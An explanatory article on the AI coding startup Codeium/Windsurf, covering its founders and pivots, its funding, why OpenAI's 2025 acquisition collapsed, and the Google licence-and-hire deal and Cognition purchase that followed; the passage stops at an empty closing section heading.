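# The leadership of Codeium and Windsurf, the failed OpenAI deal and the 2025 breakup

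## The founders and the company they built, 2021 to early 2025

Windsurf was a Californian company that made AI tools for programmers. Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded it in 2021 as Exafunction, later renamed it Codeium, and changed the name to Windsurf in April 2025. By then its main product was an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and test code. In May 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the deal had collapsed by July. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Google then hired both founders, and Cognition, a younger AI coding company, bought the remaining business.

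### Mohan and Chen

The founders had known each other since middle school. They took part in programming competitions in high school and then went to MIT together, according to the MLOps podcast's *Building the Future of AI in Software Development*. An investor from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins met them there and, according to the firm's *Windsurf* (2025), bonded with them over a shared past as "competitive mathletes". She later made their company her first investment at the firm.

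After MIT, Mohan ran the infrastructure for deep-learning models at Nuro, which builds self-driving delivery vehicles. Chen went to Meta, where he wrote software tools for virtual-reality headsets such as the Oculus Quest. *Windsurf* (Methi and Segal, 2025), a profile from the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, describes both jobs.

Mohan became chief executive. Methi and Segal give Chen no title beyond co-founder, and Chen's share of the work is hard to determine from the public record because Mohan gave the interviews. In the *Varun Mohan* episode of Lenny's Podcast, recorded in early 2025, Mohan said that he and Chen set priorities together, telling the staff which two things mattered most, and that in the early days he was the one selling the product.

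### From graphics processors to autocomplete

Exafunction's first business was managing graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, for other firms. Unlike an ordinary processor, which many programs can share, a GPU usually served one program at a time and sat idle for much of the day. Exafunction's software let a customer run its program on a machine without a GPU and sent the heavy arithmetic to GPUs elsewhere, which several programs could share. It also merged some of a model's operations to save time. In a March 2023 Latent Space interview, *97% Cheaper, Faster, Better, Correct AI*, one of the hosts cited a customer that had put three workloads on one GPU and cut its costs by 97%.

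Mohan told Lenny's Podcast that by the middle of 2022 the company had eight people, managed more than 10,000 GPUs, and had a couple of million dollars in revenue and positive cash flow. Its main customers were autonomous-vehicle and robotics firms. It had also just raised $25 million to expand this business, but the founders then dropped it.

Mohan's stated reason was that the assumption behind the infrastructure business had failed. At Nuro he had dealt with perhaps tens of different model designs, and he expected companies to keep training their own unusual models, which would let someone charge for handling the complexity. But the field converged on one design, the transformer, and on large general models built from it. His usual example was sentiment classification. A company that would once have trained a small model to tell a happy customer review from an angry one could use GPT-3 instead.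 He reasoned that if everyone ran the same kind of model, they would all need the same infrastructure, and a company selling infrastructure would have little to set it apart.

He has also given a less flattering reason. AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating* quotes him as saying on the Lightcone podcast that they killed the product "because we didn't know how to scale it". On Lenny's Podcast, he said he never hired a salesperson because he could not see how to turn a couple of million dollars of sales into hundreds of millions. The GPU business might well have stalled even if the transformer had not arrived.

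The switch took one weekend, according to AIM Research, and the new product shipped two months later. The founders chose code because they were already using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's autocomplete tool for code. Mohan told Latent Space that the team had assumed its work was too hard for such a tool. Then Copilot filled in templates, a notoriously fiddly part of C++, across a 500-line file, and the result compiled.

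Codeium, the product that came out of this, suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Methi and Segal date the first beta to October 2022. Mohan admitted that it was at first "materially worse than GitHub Copilot", which cost $10 a month, and that its only advantage was being free. The company could offer it for free because it already knew how to run models cheaply from its old business, which had not sold well enough to grow. It started with open-source models and soon trained its own, which could also fill a gap in the middle of existing code.

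### Users, then corporate customers

Mohan counted about 1,000 users at the start of 2023 and over 10,000 by March. That August he told Software Engineering Daily (2023) that hundreds of thousands of people used the tool daily. He was probably using "daily" loosely, since Silicon Republic's *Silicon Valley’s Codeium raises $65m to combine AI with coding* (2024) put the company's total at just over 300,000 developers in January 2024. By August 2024 the company claimed 700,000 active developers.

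Codeium made its money from large firms. Banks and defence contractors did not want their code to leave their own systems. Codeium trained its own models, so it could install one on a customer's servers and tune it to the customer's code. Dell, JPMorgan Chase, Zillow and the weapons maker Anduril signed up. According to Latent Space's *Windsurf*, an interview from late 2024, the founders sold to the first 30 to 40 of these customers themselves before building a sales force. They hired a vice president of sales at the end of 2023.

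### The Windsurf editor and Cascade

The second change of business was smaller because the customers stayed the same. Codeium had been an add-on for other companies' editors. The most popular of these, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, restricts what add-ons can display, so Codeium's engineers had to generate an image of the text in real time to show a proposed rewrite beside the cursor. To avoid such restrictions, they modified Visual Studio Code's open-source code and released their own IDE, the Windsurf Editor, in November 2024. Mohan said that the share of suggestions users accepted tripled after the move, even though the models were the same.

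The company also built Cascade, its coding agent, into the editor. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, such as editing files and running tests. Cascade follows what the developer has been doing (files opened, edits made, commands typed), guesses what they intend, and proposes changes across several files. It can also run commands itself. The developer reviews the result. Kevin Hou, who led product engineering, told Tiffany Chen in *Founder Mode* that the company left its chat feature out of the new editor because it did not fit the five-year plan, even though millions had used the feature in the add-on.

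Fifteen months earlier, in the August 2023 interview, Mohan had been doubtful about agents. He said the industry was "quite far" from models that could write a complete, reviewable change to a codebase. He pointed out that models could then take in about four files at once, while a large codebase has tens of thousands, and that a tool that was wrong half the time would lose developers' trust. He expected to get there gradually.

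This sort of reversal fits Mohan's general view of startups. "Every single insight we have is a depreciating insight," he said on the Lightcone podcast, arguing that a startup that stops finding new ones and acting on them is slowly dying. He told Lenny's Podcast that the company should make its existing product "look silly" every six to twelve months. He also wanted people who would not lose heart when a bet went wrong, because he expected many to fail. His approach is easier to recommend after one's bets have succeeded, as both of his had, but he did act on it while the GPU business was still making money, when doing so is hardest.

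### Three names

The company was called Exafunction from 2021, but it is less clear when it became Codeium. Cognition's *The Next Chapter*, the company's own announcement of its last name change, dates the change to 2022. But in August 2023, Software Engineering Daily's *Modern Coding Superpowers with Varun Mohan* (2023) still described Codeium as one of Exafunction's products. By January 2024 the press was calling the company Codeium. Most likely, the product took the name in 2022 and the company followed over the next year or so. A June 2026 statement by Jeff Wang, the company's head of business, which Messina reposted in *RIP Windsurf*, supports this. Wang recalled that the Windsurf brand had lasted less than a year and a half and Codeium about as long.

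Codeium changed its name to Windsurf in April 2025, according to Cognition's *Changelist* (2025). Most users already called the company by its editor's name. Neowin's *Codeium is now Windsurf, launches Windsurf plugin for JetBrains to reach enterprises* reported that the company also wanted to end confusion over the spelling of "Codeium". Until September 2024, there had been a competitor called Codium.

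### Funding and revenue

Exafunction announced its first two rounds together in April 2022. Silicon Republic reported the third, and Codeium announced the fourth itself.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seed | $3 million | Greenoaks | – |
| April 2022 | Series A | $25 million | Greenoaks | – |
| January 2024 | Series B | $65 million | Kleiner Perkins | $500 million (reported) |
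| August 2024 | Series C | $150 million | General Catalyst | $1.25 billion |

That makes $243 million in all. In February 2025 the company was reportedly in talks to raise more at a valuation of $2.85 billion. Garfinkle (2025) takes this figure from TechCrunch in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. OpenAI's offer about two months later was only slightly above the valuation investors were already discussing.

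Estimates conflict on the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Codeium claimed an ARR of at least $10 million from corporate customers in August 2024. Methi and Segal put total ARR at $12 million late that year, $40 million in February 2025 and $100 million by April. Sacra gives the same figure for February but estimates only $82 million for July. The April and July figures can both be right only if Windsurf lost substantial business in between, and reaching $100 million would have required ARR to more than double in two months. The $82 million estimate is safer, and it still means ARR grew about sevenfold in well under a year.

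### The staff and their shares

Mohan liked to say he wanted the company to be a "dehydrated entity", with each new hire adding a little water. A team could hire only when it was "underwater". He argued that surplus people invent work for themselves and then have to persuade everyone else that it matters. He asked candidates how hard they were willing to work and distrusted the answer "I work very smart". He worried less about a slacker's lost output than about the effect on the four people sitting nearby, who would wonder why they should care.

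The company still grew fast, from eight people in mid-2022 to 80 in August 2024 and about 160 by spring 2025. By then, more than 80 worked in sales and related jobs, and just over 50 were engineers. Mohan said he wanted the smallest company that could meet its ambitions, rather than a small company for its own sake. The ambition was to cut the time it takes to build software by 99%.

Three people below the founders were important to later events. Wang, the head of business, appears with Mohan in *Codeium’s Varun Mohan and Jeff Wang on Unleashing the Power of AI* (Caulfield). Graham Moreno led sales. Hou, a member of the founding team, wrote code and at various times ran the product demonstrations, the blog and the social media accounts.

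Startups pay people like these partly in shares or options, which employees earn over a vesting schedule, commonly four years. An employee who leaves during the first part of that schedule, called the cliff and commonly one year long, earns none of them. Accelerated vesting treats unearned shares or options as earned ahead of schedule, often when a company changes hands. If staff numbers doubled between the end of August 2024 and April 2025, about half the April workforce, or more if anyone had left, was too new to complete a one-year cliff before the end of August 2025.

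### Dependence on the AI labs

In 2023 Codeium ran on its own models, and one of the Latent Space hosts said that a company building on OpenAI could never have offered the product for free. With Cascade, Windsurf came to rely on outside models for high-level planning, mainly those of large AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It kept its own small models for autocomplete and for searching a codebase.

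This left Windsurf vulnerable to high model costs. A lab charges by the amount of text its model reads and writes, and an agent working through a task in many steps uses a lot of it. Windsurf charged its customers a subscription. In April 2025 its Pro plan cost $15 a month for 500 prompts, or three cents a prompt for a customer who used them all. If the lab charged more than that for an average prompt, Windsurf lost money on those customers. Sacra reports that Windsurf's margins were negative and attributes this to the price of the labs' models.

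Windsurf's other weakness was that it depended on AI labs for its models. A lab could raise its prices, ration its capacity or stop selling. Offering models from several labs gave Windsurf some protection, but not much against losing a popular one, because developers who wanted it could switch to another editor. The labs also had competing coding tools. Windsurf later released SWE-1, its own family of models for software engineering, which would in time have reduced this dependence. But in spring 2025 it was still buying the most important part of its product from competitors, and if one of them bought Windsurf, the others would be supplying a rival.

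## Why the sale to OpenAI failed

Windsurf was OpenAI's second choice. In 2024 OpenAI approached Anysphere, the startup behind Windsurf's main competitor, Cursor. It tried again in early 2025, during a new surge in Cursor's popularity. According to CNBC's *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*, neither approach got far. Anysphere was in a strong position to refuse, since investors were discussing valuing it at close to $10 billion. OpenAI met more than 20 AI coding companies in all.

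OpenAI's talks with Windsurf became public on 16 April 2025, when Bloomberg and then CNBC reported a price of about $3 billion, which would have made it OpenAI's largest acquisition. In early May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI reaches agreement to buy startup Windsurf for US$3 billion* reported that OpenAI had agreed to the purchase, citing people familiar with the matter. The same day, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, Mohan posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X. No announcement came the next day or in the following two months. In *Why Google dismembered a promising AI coding startup*, Lee (2025) found no formal statement of the acquisition from either company.

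On 11 July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle that the exclusivity period, which had begun in May and barred Windsurf from negotiating with other buyers, had expired. Google and Windsurf announced the same day that the founders were leaving for Google.

### How firm the agreement was

Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Windsurf ever reached a deal. In July, Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) still referred to an "agreement". Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (2025) called it an "attempt", and The Information's *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP* described months of "discussions".

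These accounts conflict less than they seem to. heise online's *OpenAI has apparently bought AI code startup Windsurf*, summarising Bloomberg's May report, said that the two sides had agreed on a sum but had not finalised the transaction. When a startup is sold, the parties usually first settle the price and main terms in a short, mostly non-binding letter that gives the buyer a period of exclusivity to examine the company. They then sign a binding contract.

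How the deal ended suggests that it never got past the first stage. If Windsurf had signed a contract, it would normally have had to terminate it before turning to Google, and the expiry of an exclusivity period would not have freed it. Most likely, OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a price but OpenAI had no enforceable right to buy. This is an inference, because the documents are not public.

### Microsoft's right to the technology

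The most widely reported obstacle was a contract that OpenAI had signed in 2023 with Microsoft, its largest backer. It gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) explained that this included anything OpenAI obtained by acquiring another company. Microsoft also owned GitHub Copilot, the tool that Codeium had set out to compete with. If OpenAI bought Windsurf for $3 billion, Microsoft could use its competitor's technology without paying for it.

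OpenAI therefore wanted an exception. On 16 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the companies were "at a standoff" over this, in a passage quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*. According to Axios, OpenAI argued that an exception might spare both companies trouble with regulators, because Microsoft already owned a competing product.

Two people familiar with Windsurf's discussions told The Information that its team had also raised concerns about how the product would fit into the Microsoft agreement. Siegler found this odd in a later post, since the sellers would collect $3 billion whatever Microsoft received. One possible explanation is that they were to take part of the price in OpenAI shares, which would have given them a stake in what happened after the sale, but the split between cash and shares is not public. The founders may also have disliked their future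 work going to Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

Microsoft had little reason to give way. OpenAI had promised recent investors a corporate restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval, and the two companies were arguing over how large a stake Microsoft would receive. They also disagreed about a clause that would sharply limit Microsoft's access once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. Two days after the Journal's report, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and keep the existing contract, as Siegler noted in an update. That contract already covered Windsurf's technology, so Microsoft could wait until OpenAI's exclusivity with Windsurf expired.

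OpenAI also had a threat to make, as its executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* puts Windsurf "at the heart" of this threat, which is probably an exaggeration. According to Axios, the restructuring mattered far more to both sides than access to Windsurf's code.

OpenAI failed to get its exception, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, which relays The Information's reporting. Thurrott adds that Microsoft had agreed to an exception for io, the designer Jony Ive's hardware startup, because it had no plans to make such devices, but refused one for Windsurf because Windsurf's products competed with Microsoft's. This is plausible, but Thurrott gives no source.

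Nothing in the reported terms gave Microsoft a veto over what OpenAI bought, although Thurrott also writes that Microsoft "refused to authorize the transaction". Siegler likewise points out the lack of a veto in *An OpenAI Acquisition Turns Into a Google 'Hackqusition'*. OpenAI could have completed the purchase and let Microsoft have the technology. Microsoft's refusal made the deal less attractive, but OpenAI or Windsurf still had to decide that it was no longer worth completing.

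### Anthropic's cut

In early June, about a month after Bloomberg reported the agreement, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had some capacity through other suppliers, but too little at first to meet demand. Windsurf removed the three models for users on free plans or trials unless they supplied a key from their own Anthropic account. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use it instead. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was available only to users with their own key.

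Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained at a conference that week why the company had cut Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He said Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and preferred to serve lasting partners. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) describes the move as striking because Windsurf was still independent, as far as the public knew.

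Cognition, Windsurf's later owner, hosts Windsurf's reply on its website as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf wrote that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf". It also said the "magic" of its product had never been limited to the model, which is hard to reconcile with its rush to replace three models.

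The shortage of computing capacity was probably the less important of Kaplan's two reasons. Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July, within days of the OpenAI deal collapsing and Cognition buying the company.

Anthropic's cut to Windsurf's Claude access could have damaged the sale because Claude was the hardest model to replace. Jeff Wang, who became chief executive after Mohan left, told Axios in *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* that Anthropic had held a clear lead in coding for months. Without Claude, a Windsurf owned by OpenAI could have lost developers to Cursor, and the cut let OpenAI see some of that damage before it had paid anything.

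OpenAI could hardly have been surprised that Anthropic, a competitor, would not want to supply it, and it had its own models to offer in place of Claude. None of the reports on the collapse names Anthropic as the reason either side left. Anthropic's cut to Windsurf's access to Claude probably mattered more to Windsurf than to OpenAI. Windsurf was already losing a supplier as if OpenAI owned it, but its shareholders had not received OpenAI's money, and the harm grew the longer the sale stayed open.

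### Whether OpenAI lost interest

The blog post *Tech Things* makes the bluntest case that OpenAI walked away: "it has to be OpenAI backing out, right?" It argues that $3 billion was far too much for an editor that had fewer users than Cursor and little technology that others could not copy. Developers could also easily switch to a competing tool. Restricting Windsurf to OpenAI's models would make the product worse and drive customers away, but if OpenAI kept offering competitors' models, it was unclear what it would gain from owning the editor.

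Siegler wondered whether part of OpenAI was content to see the deal fail. Cursor had most of the momentum, and Thrive Capital was a major investor in both OpenAI and Cursor's maker. OpenAI was also building its own coding tools, and released one, Codex CLI, the day the Windsurf talks became public.

The price was less extravagant than *Tech Things* suggests, at least by the standards of that spring. OpenAI's $3 billion offer was about 75 times Windsurf's annual recurring revenue in February, but the valuation under discussion for Anysphere was nearly 100 times the roughly $100 million it was generating in January. Anysphere was growing quickly, so its multiple would have been lower by April. OpenAI's offer was also close to the valuation that Windsurf's investors had already been discussing, and Google later paid $2.4 billion without acquiring the company.

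The June negotiations are also evidence that OpenAI did not lose interest early. More than a month after settling the price, it was still asking Microsoft for an exception for Windsurf, even though it needed Microsoft's goodwill for the restructuring. OpenAI may have lost interest after that, especially once it became clear that Microsoft would not yield. But no reporting supports this, and neither *Tech Things* nor Siegler cites anyone with knowledge of OpenAI's thinking.

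### Whether Windsurf chose to leave

By contrast, The Information reported in its headline that the startup ended the talks. In the story's opening, it reported only that the discussions "have ended", so the headline alone is weak evidence. The headline is consistent, though, with the concerns that Windsurf's team had raised about Microsoft.

Windsurf also had alternatives. Siegler wrote that Meta had apparently been talking to the company, and Google's deal was ready to announce on the day OpenAI confirmed that exclusivity had lapsed. A deal of that size almost certainly took more than an afternoon to negotiate. The exact expiry date is not public, but The Information reported that the OpenAI talks had ended "in recent days", which would have left some time for negotiations.

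By July, the founders and investors may well have preferred Google's $2.4 billion to OpenAI's $3 billion. After two months, the OpenAI deal had no closing date and still depended on resolving a dispute with Microsoft that Windsurf could not settle. Google's offer had few conditions, and Google could pay for a licence and hire the people it wanted without Microsoft's agreement.

This explains why Windsurf might have left once OpenAI's exclusivity period ended, but not why OpenAI had failed to complete the purchase before then.

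### Weighing the explanations

The Microsoft dispute best explains why the deal failed. The Journal reported the standoff almost four weeks before the deal collapsed, so neither side can have invented it afterwards as an excuse. The Information's sources then described the same problem from Windsurf's side. In August, an Axios article based on an interview with Wang said the deal had fallen apart "largely" over Microsoft's access, though it did not attribute that judgement to him. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* was more cautious, citing reports that the tension was "one cause".

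All of this rests on anonymous sources. The people who spoke on the record addressed narrower points. Kaplan explained why Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access, and Wang confirmed that Anthropic "looked at us differently" because of OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that exclusivity had expired, which does not explain why the sale had not closed by then.

Most of the explanations are compatible. Most likely, the dispute with Microsoft held up the purchase until exclusivity ran out, the loss of Claude made waiting more damaging to Windsurf, and Google then offered an alternative. The main disagreement is over who gave up first. *The Information* reports in its headline that Windsurf did, while *Tech Things* guesses that it was OpenAI. The headline deserves more weight because it comes from reporters with sources close to the talks. It is also possible that neither side formally withdrew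 and the exclusivity period lapsed.

Internal documents from OpenAI or Microsoft could settle the matter. Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies has already made many of their emails, messages and depositions public, and GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case to trace the history of the partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI also reached a later deal, which Peers judged a win for Microsoft in *Microsoft Comes Out of OpenAI Deal a Winner; Risks in AI Financing*. Whatever that deal says about acquired technology, it came too late for this sale, because Google and Cognition had long since divided Windsurf between them.

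## The two deals of July 2025: Google's licence and Cognition's purchase

On Friday 11 July 2025 Google hired Mohan, Chen and some of Windsurf's research and development staff, and licensed some of the company's technology without buying the company. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf the following Monday.

### What Google paid for

The widely reported figure of $2.4 billion for Google's deal comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Google declined to discuss the financial terms, according to Bloomberg Law. Google said it was taking no stake in Windsurf, and a source told Reuters that it would have no controlling interest either.

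The licence was non-exclusive. Windsurf still owned its technology and could license it to others, according to Newsio's *Google hires Windsurf CEO Varun Mohan, others in latest AI talent deal* (2025), which appears to be a copy of a CNBC report. The reports refer only to "certain" or "some" technology, so it is unclear whether the licence covered the editor, the Cascade agent, the SWE-1 models or all of them.

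Google probably wanted the people more than the code. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was welcoming "top AI coding talent" to Google DeepMind, its AI research division, to work on coding agents. The licence was still useful because it removed much of the risk that engineers who had spent years on Windsurf's systems would be accused of taking trade secrets if they built something similar at Google. Microsoft had dealt with a related risk when it hired the founders and 70 employees of Inflection AI in March 2024. According to the American Action Forum, a policy research group, Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

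The number of people Google took is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law described "a small group of staffers". Windsurf's statement on the day, which Cognition now hosts as *The Next Stage of Windsurf*, mentioned "some members of our R&D team". Three days later Jeff Wang, by then interim chief executive, told staff in a note that Cognition published that "we lost our founders and our research team." All three descriptions can be true if Google took most of the people who trained Windsurf's models and only some of those who built the product. Wang later told Axios that the departed research effort had been "very expensive" in both staff and computing, and that there was value in not developing one's own models. He may be right, but he had no other position to take, because without those researchers Windsurf would find it much harder to reduce its dependence on the AI labs.

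### Why a buyer would license and hire

A licence-and-hire deal gives the buyer a startup's leaders and the right to use its technology, while the startup remains a separate company. The press also calls it a "reverse acquihire". *Windsurf’s Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* (Dotan and Newcomer, 2025) lists four precedents: Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept, Google's with Character.AI, and Meta's with Scale AI. The Scale deal differed in that Meta also bought 49% of the company.

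The usual explanation is that these deals avoid merger review. Under US law, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing most acquisitions above a certain value (about $126 million in 2025). They must then wait, usually 30 days, but much longer if the agencies ask for more information. Hiring people does not count as an acquisition. A non-exclusive licence generally does not either, because the seller keeps the asset and can license it again. This may be why Google accepted terms that let Windsurf deal with Google's competitors. Google also had more reason than most to avoid a review, because US courts had ruled against it in two monopoly cases within the previous year.

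Dotan and Newcomer think this explanation is incomplete. Buyers adopted the structure while Lina Khan, who was hostile to large technology mergers, chaired the FTC, but they kept using it after she left. In Dotan and Newcomer's view, speed had become the main attraction. Meta was hiring AI researchers so aggressively that its competitors saw any delay as a liability. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, was running a new team at Meta within weeks of Meta's deal with Scale, and Windsurf's former staff had reportedly settled in at Google by 15 July, four days after the announcement.

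Avoiding merger review is partly why a licence is faster than an acquisition, since the review is one of the main causes of delay. An acquirer also has to spend time examining the target's contracts, debts and legal disputes because it will inherit them, whereas a licensee inherits very little.

Another benefit, a senior Silicon Valley lawyer told Dotan and Newcomer, is "not having to acquire the legacy that comes with the company", by which the lawyer meant older or incompatible technology. At Windsurf the legacy would also have included a sales force of more than 80 people, corporate customers with software installed on their own servers, and subscriptions that lost money whenever a customer used an expensive model heavily. Google already had a large sales organisation and its own models, so it had little use for most of this.

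The drawback of this structure for the buyer, though, is that a competitor can buy the rest of the company. Google paid $2.4 billion but did not acquire the product, the brand or the customers, so they were still available to a competitor.

In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a television interview that the agency was "beginning to examine" such deals to make sure they were not a way around merger review, as Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to license technology from the startup Groq and hire its chief executive, in a deal that Senator Warren's office (2026) valued at $20 billion. Forbes called the deal "a merger without the paperwork", according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

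Two law firms read Ferguson's remarks slightly differently. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) stressed hires that come with licences, access to data or other side agreements, which describes Google's deal with Windsurf well. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) separated two concerns. The procedural concern is that companies may be using the structure to avoid a notification they would otherwise have to file. The other is that a large company can weaken a young competitor by taking its key people, even if it never buys the business. The second concern would be harder to apply to Windsurf, which kept operating and agreed within days to join another AI coding company.

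Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal named the Windsurf deal in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department that Warren's office publicised on 4 February 2026. They had first complained about the practice in July 2024, and in the letter they counted Scale, Windsurf and Groq as new cases. Neither the letter nor Ferguson's interview announced a case against Google over Windsurf.

### Who received Google's money

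When a company is sold, its shareholders sell their shares to the buyer. In a licence-and-hire deal, the money goes through the company instead. Walker (2025), writing in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* the day after the announcement, said that Google paid Windsurf for the licence and Windsurf passed the fee on to its shareholders as a dividend. Walker is head of insights at Carta, whose software startups use to track who owns their shares.

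Investors own shares, so they would have received their part automatically. The $2.4 billion was about ten times the total they had invested.

Employees were in a weaker position because many startup workers hold options instead of shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which the holder can do only once the option has vested. Unvested options therefore carry no claim to a dividend. Many option agreements speed up vesting when another company acquires the employer, but Google had deliberately avoided acquiring Windsurf, so such a clause might never have taken effect. Walker pointed out that even if it had, the employees would have held vested options, not shares.

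By 13 July, Walker had updated a more critical post in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, writing that people with vested equity would apparently be paid for their shares. He still did not know what would happen to unvested equity or to employees who had not reached their one-year cliff, who he believed made up most of the staff. According to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*, people who had joined in the past year reportedly got nothing from Google's deal.

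Walker was probably right about the proportion. Maginative put the workforce at 80 in August 2024 and 250 in July 2025, which would mean at least two-thirds of the staff had joined in the previous eleven months or so.

The size of the dividend is harder to establish because the sources disagree about what the $2.4 billion covered. Reuters' source described all of it as licence fees. CNBC's source, as quoted by LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, said it was for "licensing fees and for compensation". The difference matters to everyone who stayed behind, because a licence fee goes to Windsurf, which can share it among all its shareholders, while compensation goes to the people Google hired.

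CNBC's version seems more likely, since Google is unlikely to have hired a startup's founders and researchers without paying them. But neither company published the split or the amounts that Mohan, Chen or any investor received. Dotan and Newcomer wrote that, according to early reports, Mohan and the investors did very well while many employees got little. Their account fits the structure of the deal but includes no figures. Any precise division of the money is an outside estimate unless it comes from the companies' own records.

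### The interim leadership

Wang, who had joined in mid-2023, became interim chief executive on 11 July, and Graham Moreno became president. Both came from the commercial side, which suited the plan Windsurf announced that day to concentrate on large corporate customers and adapt the wider market's inventions for their use. Windsurf said that developers now had many other tools to choose from.

Wang refers to Windsurf's new chief technology officer only as Kevin. This is almost certainly Kevin Lu, whom The Org's *Kevin Lu* lists in that job, and not Kevin Hou, who had led product engineering. Lu had studied computer science and physics at MIT and traded options at Citadel Securities before joining Exafunction in February 2022. He therefore joined while the company was still a GPU business and worked through both of its changes of direction.

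### The weekend of 11 to 14 July

Wang has given the most detailed account of what followed. He was one of the negotiators and went on to run Windsurf under Cognition, so he had reason to present the outcome as a rescue. Cognition's leaders have confirmed the main dates, but they were also parties to the deal.

Wang's account begins with an all-hands meeting on the Friday, which he later told Axios was the lowest point of the affair. He said that "people were crying" and that everyone thought the company was dead.

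Windsurf could carry on alone, as it said publicly that day it would. It still had its product, its customers and the rights to its technology. But its corporate customers had just read that the founders had left, and its remaining engineers were obvious targets for recruiters. It could also share out whatever money was left and close, a possibility Walker raised from outside the company, or it could look for a buyer.

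Wang told staff on the Monday that "our options were excellent", but Dotan and Newcomer's reporting suggests that he overstated them. They heard that Windsurf employees had approached two AI startups over the weekend about a sale, and that both chief executives declined to discuss it. There may have been other bidders, and those employees may not have been speaking for Wang, but at least some of the obvious buyers were not interested.

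Wang says Cognition got in touch at about 5:30pm on Friday. Russell Kaplan, one of Cognition's leaders, wrote on X that the first call came after 5pm, which is consistent. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, remembers the approach as a cold message, according to Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*. The two sides signed a letter of intent on Saturday, the day Wu recalls a handshake. They worked on the full contract through Sunday night and signed it at 9:30am on Monday.

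Cognition's deal took 64 hours from the first message to a binding agreement, which OpenAI had not reached in two months. The law firms Wilson Sonsini (2025), for Windsurf, and Latham & Watkins (2025), for Cognition, credit 31 lawyers between them, including specialists in tax, antitrust and employee pay. Both companies also had reason to hurry. The longer Windsurf went without an owner, the more staff and customers it could lose, and they were much of what Cognition was buying. Cognition also had no partner with a claim on whatever it acquired, as OpenAI had with Microsoft.

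### What Cognition bought

Cognition made Devin, a coding agent that works largely on its own. A developer gives it a task and reviews the result later, whereas someone using Windsurf's editor stays involved throughout. Wang told staff in a note that a team would use the two together, planning its work in Windsurf, handing pieces of it to several copies of Devin, and writing the hardest parts itself.

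The companies also needed different kinds of staff. Google had taken much of Windsurf's engineering talent but left intact the sales and marketing teams, which Cognition had been looking to build up. "Not only did the products not overlap, but the teams didn't really overlap," Wang told Axios. In the note he called Cognition the only team Windsurf had been scared of. At the time Cognition had raised more than $300 million, and investors had most recently valued it at $4 billion.

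Cognition bought Windsurf in an ordinary acquisition, taking its intellectual property, product, trademark and brand, business and remaining staff. Google kept its licence, so both companies could use at least some of the same technology, which Cognition would own. The companies expected the purchase to close in a few months, and Windsurf was to keep operating independently until then.

On the day of the announcement, Cognition said the business it was buying had $82 million in ARR, more than 350 enterprise customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. Wang, speaking for the seller, added that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter.

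Neither company disclosed the price. The podcast notes for 20VC's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on Acquiring Windsurf* (2025) refer to "the $220M Windsurf deal". This figure is plausible but unconfirmed, because it appears in a list of topics, not a quotation from Wu, and the same notes give the wrong day for the acquisition. If it is right, Cognition paid about 2.7 times Windsurf's annual revenue. OpenAI's offer was worth about 37 times the same revenue. Part of that gap reflects the loss of the founders and researchers, and part probably reflects that Windsurf needed a buyer that weekend much more than Cognition needed to buy.

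### The terms for staff

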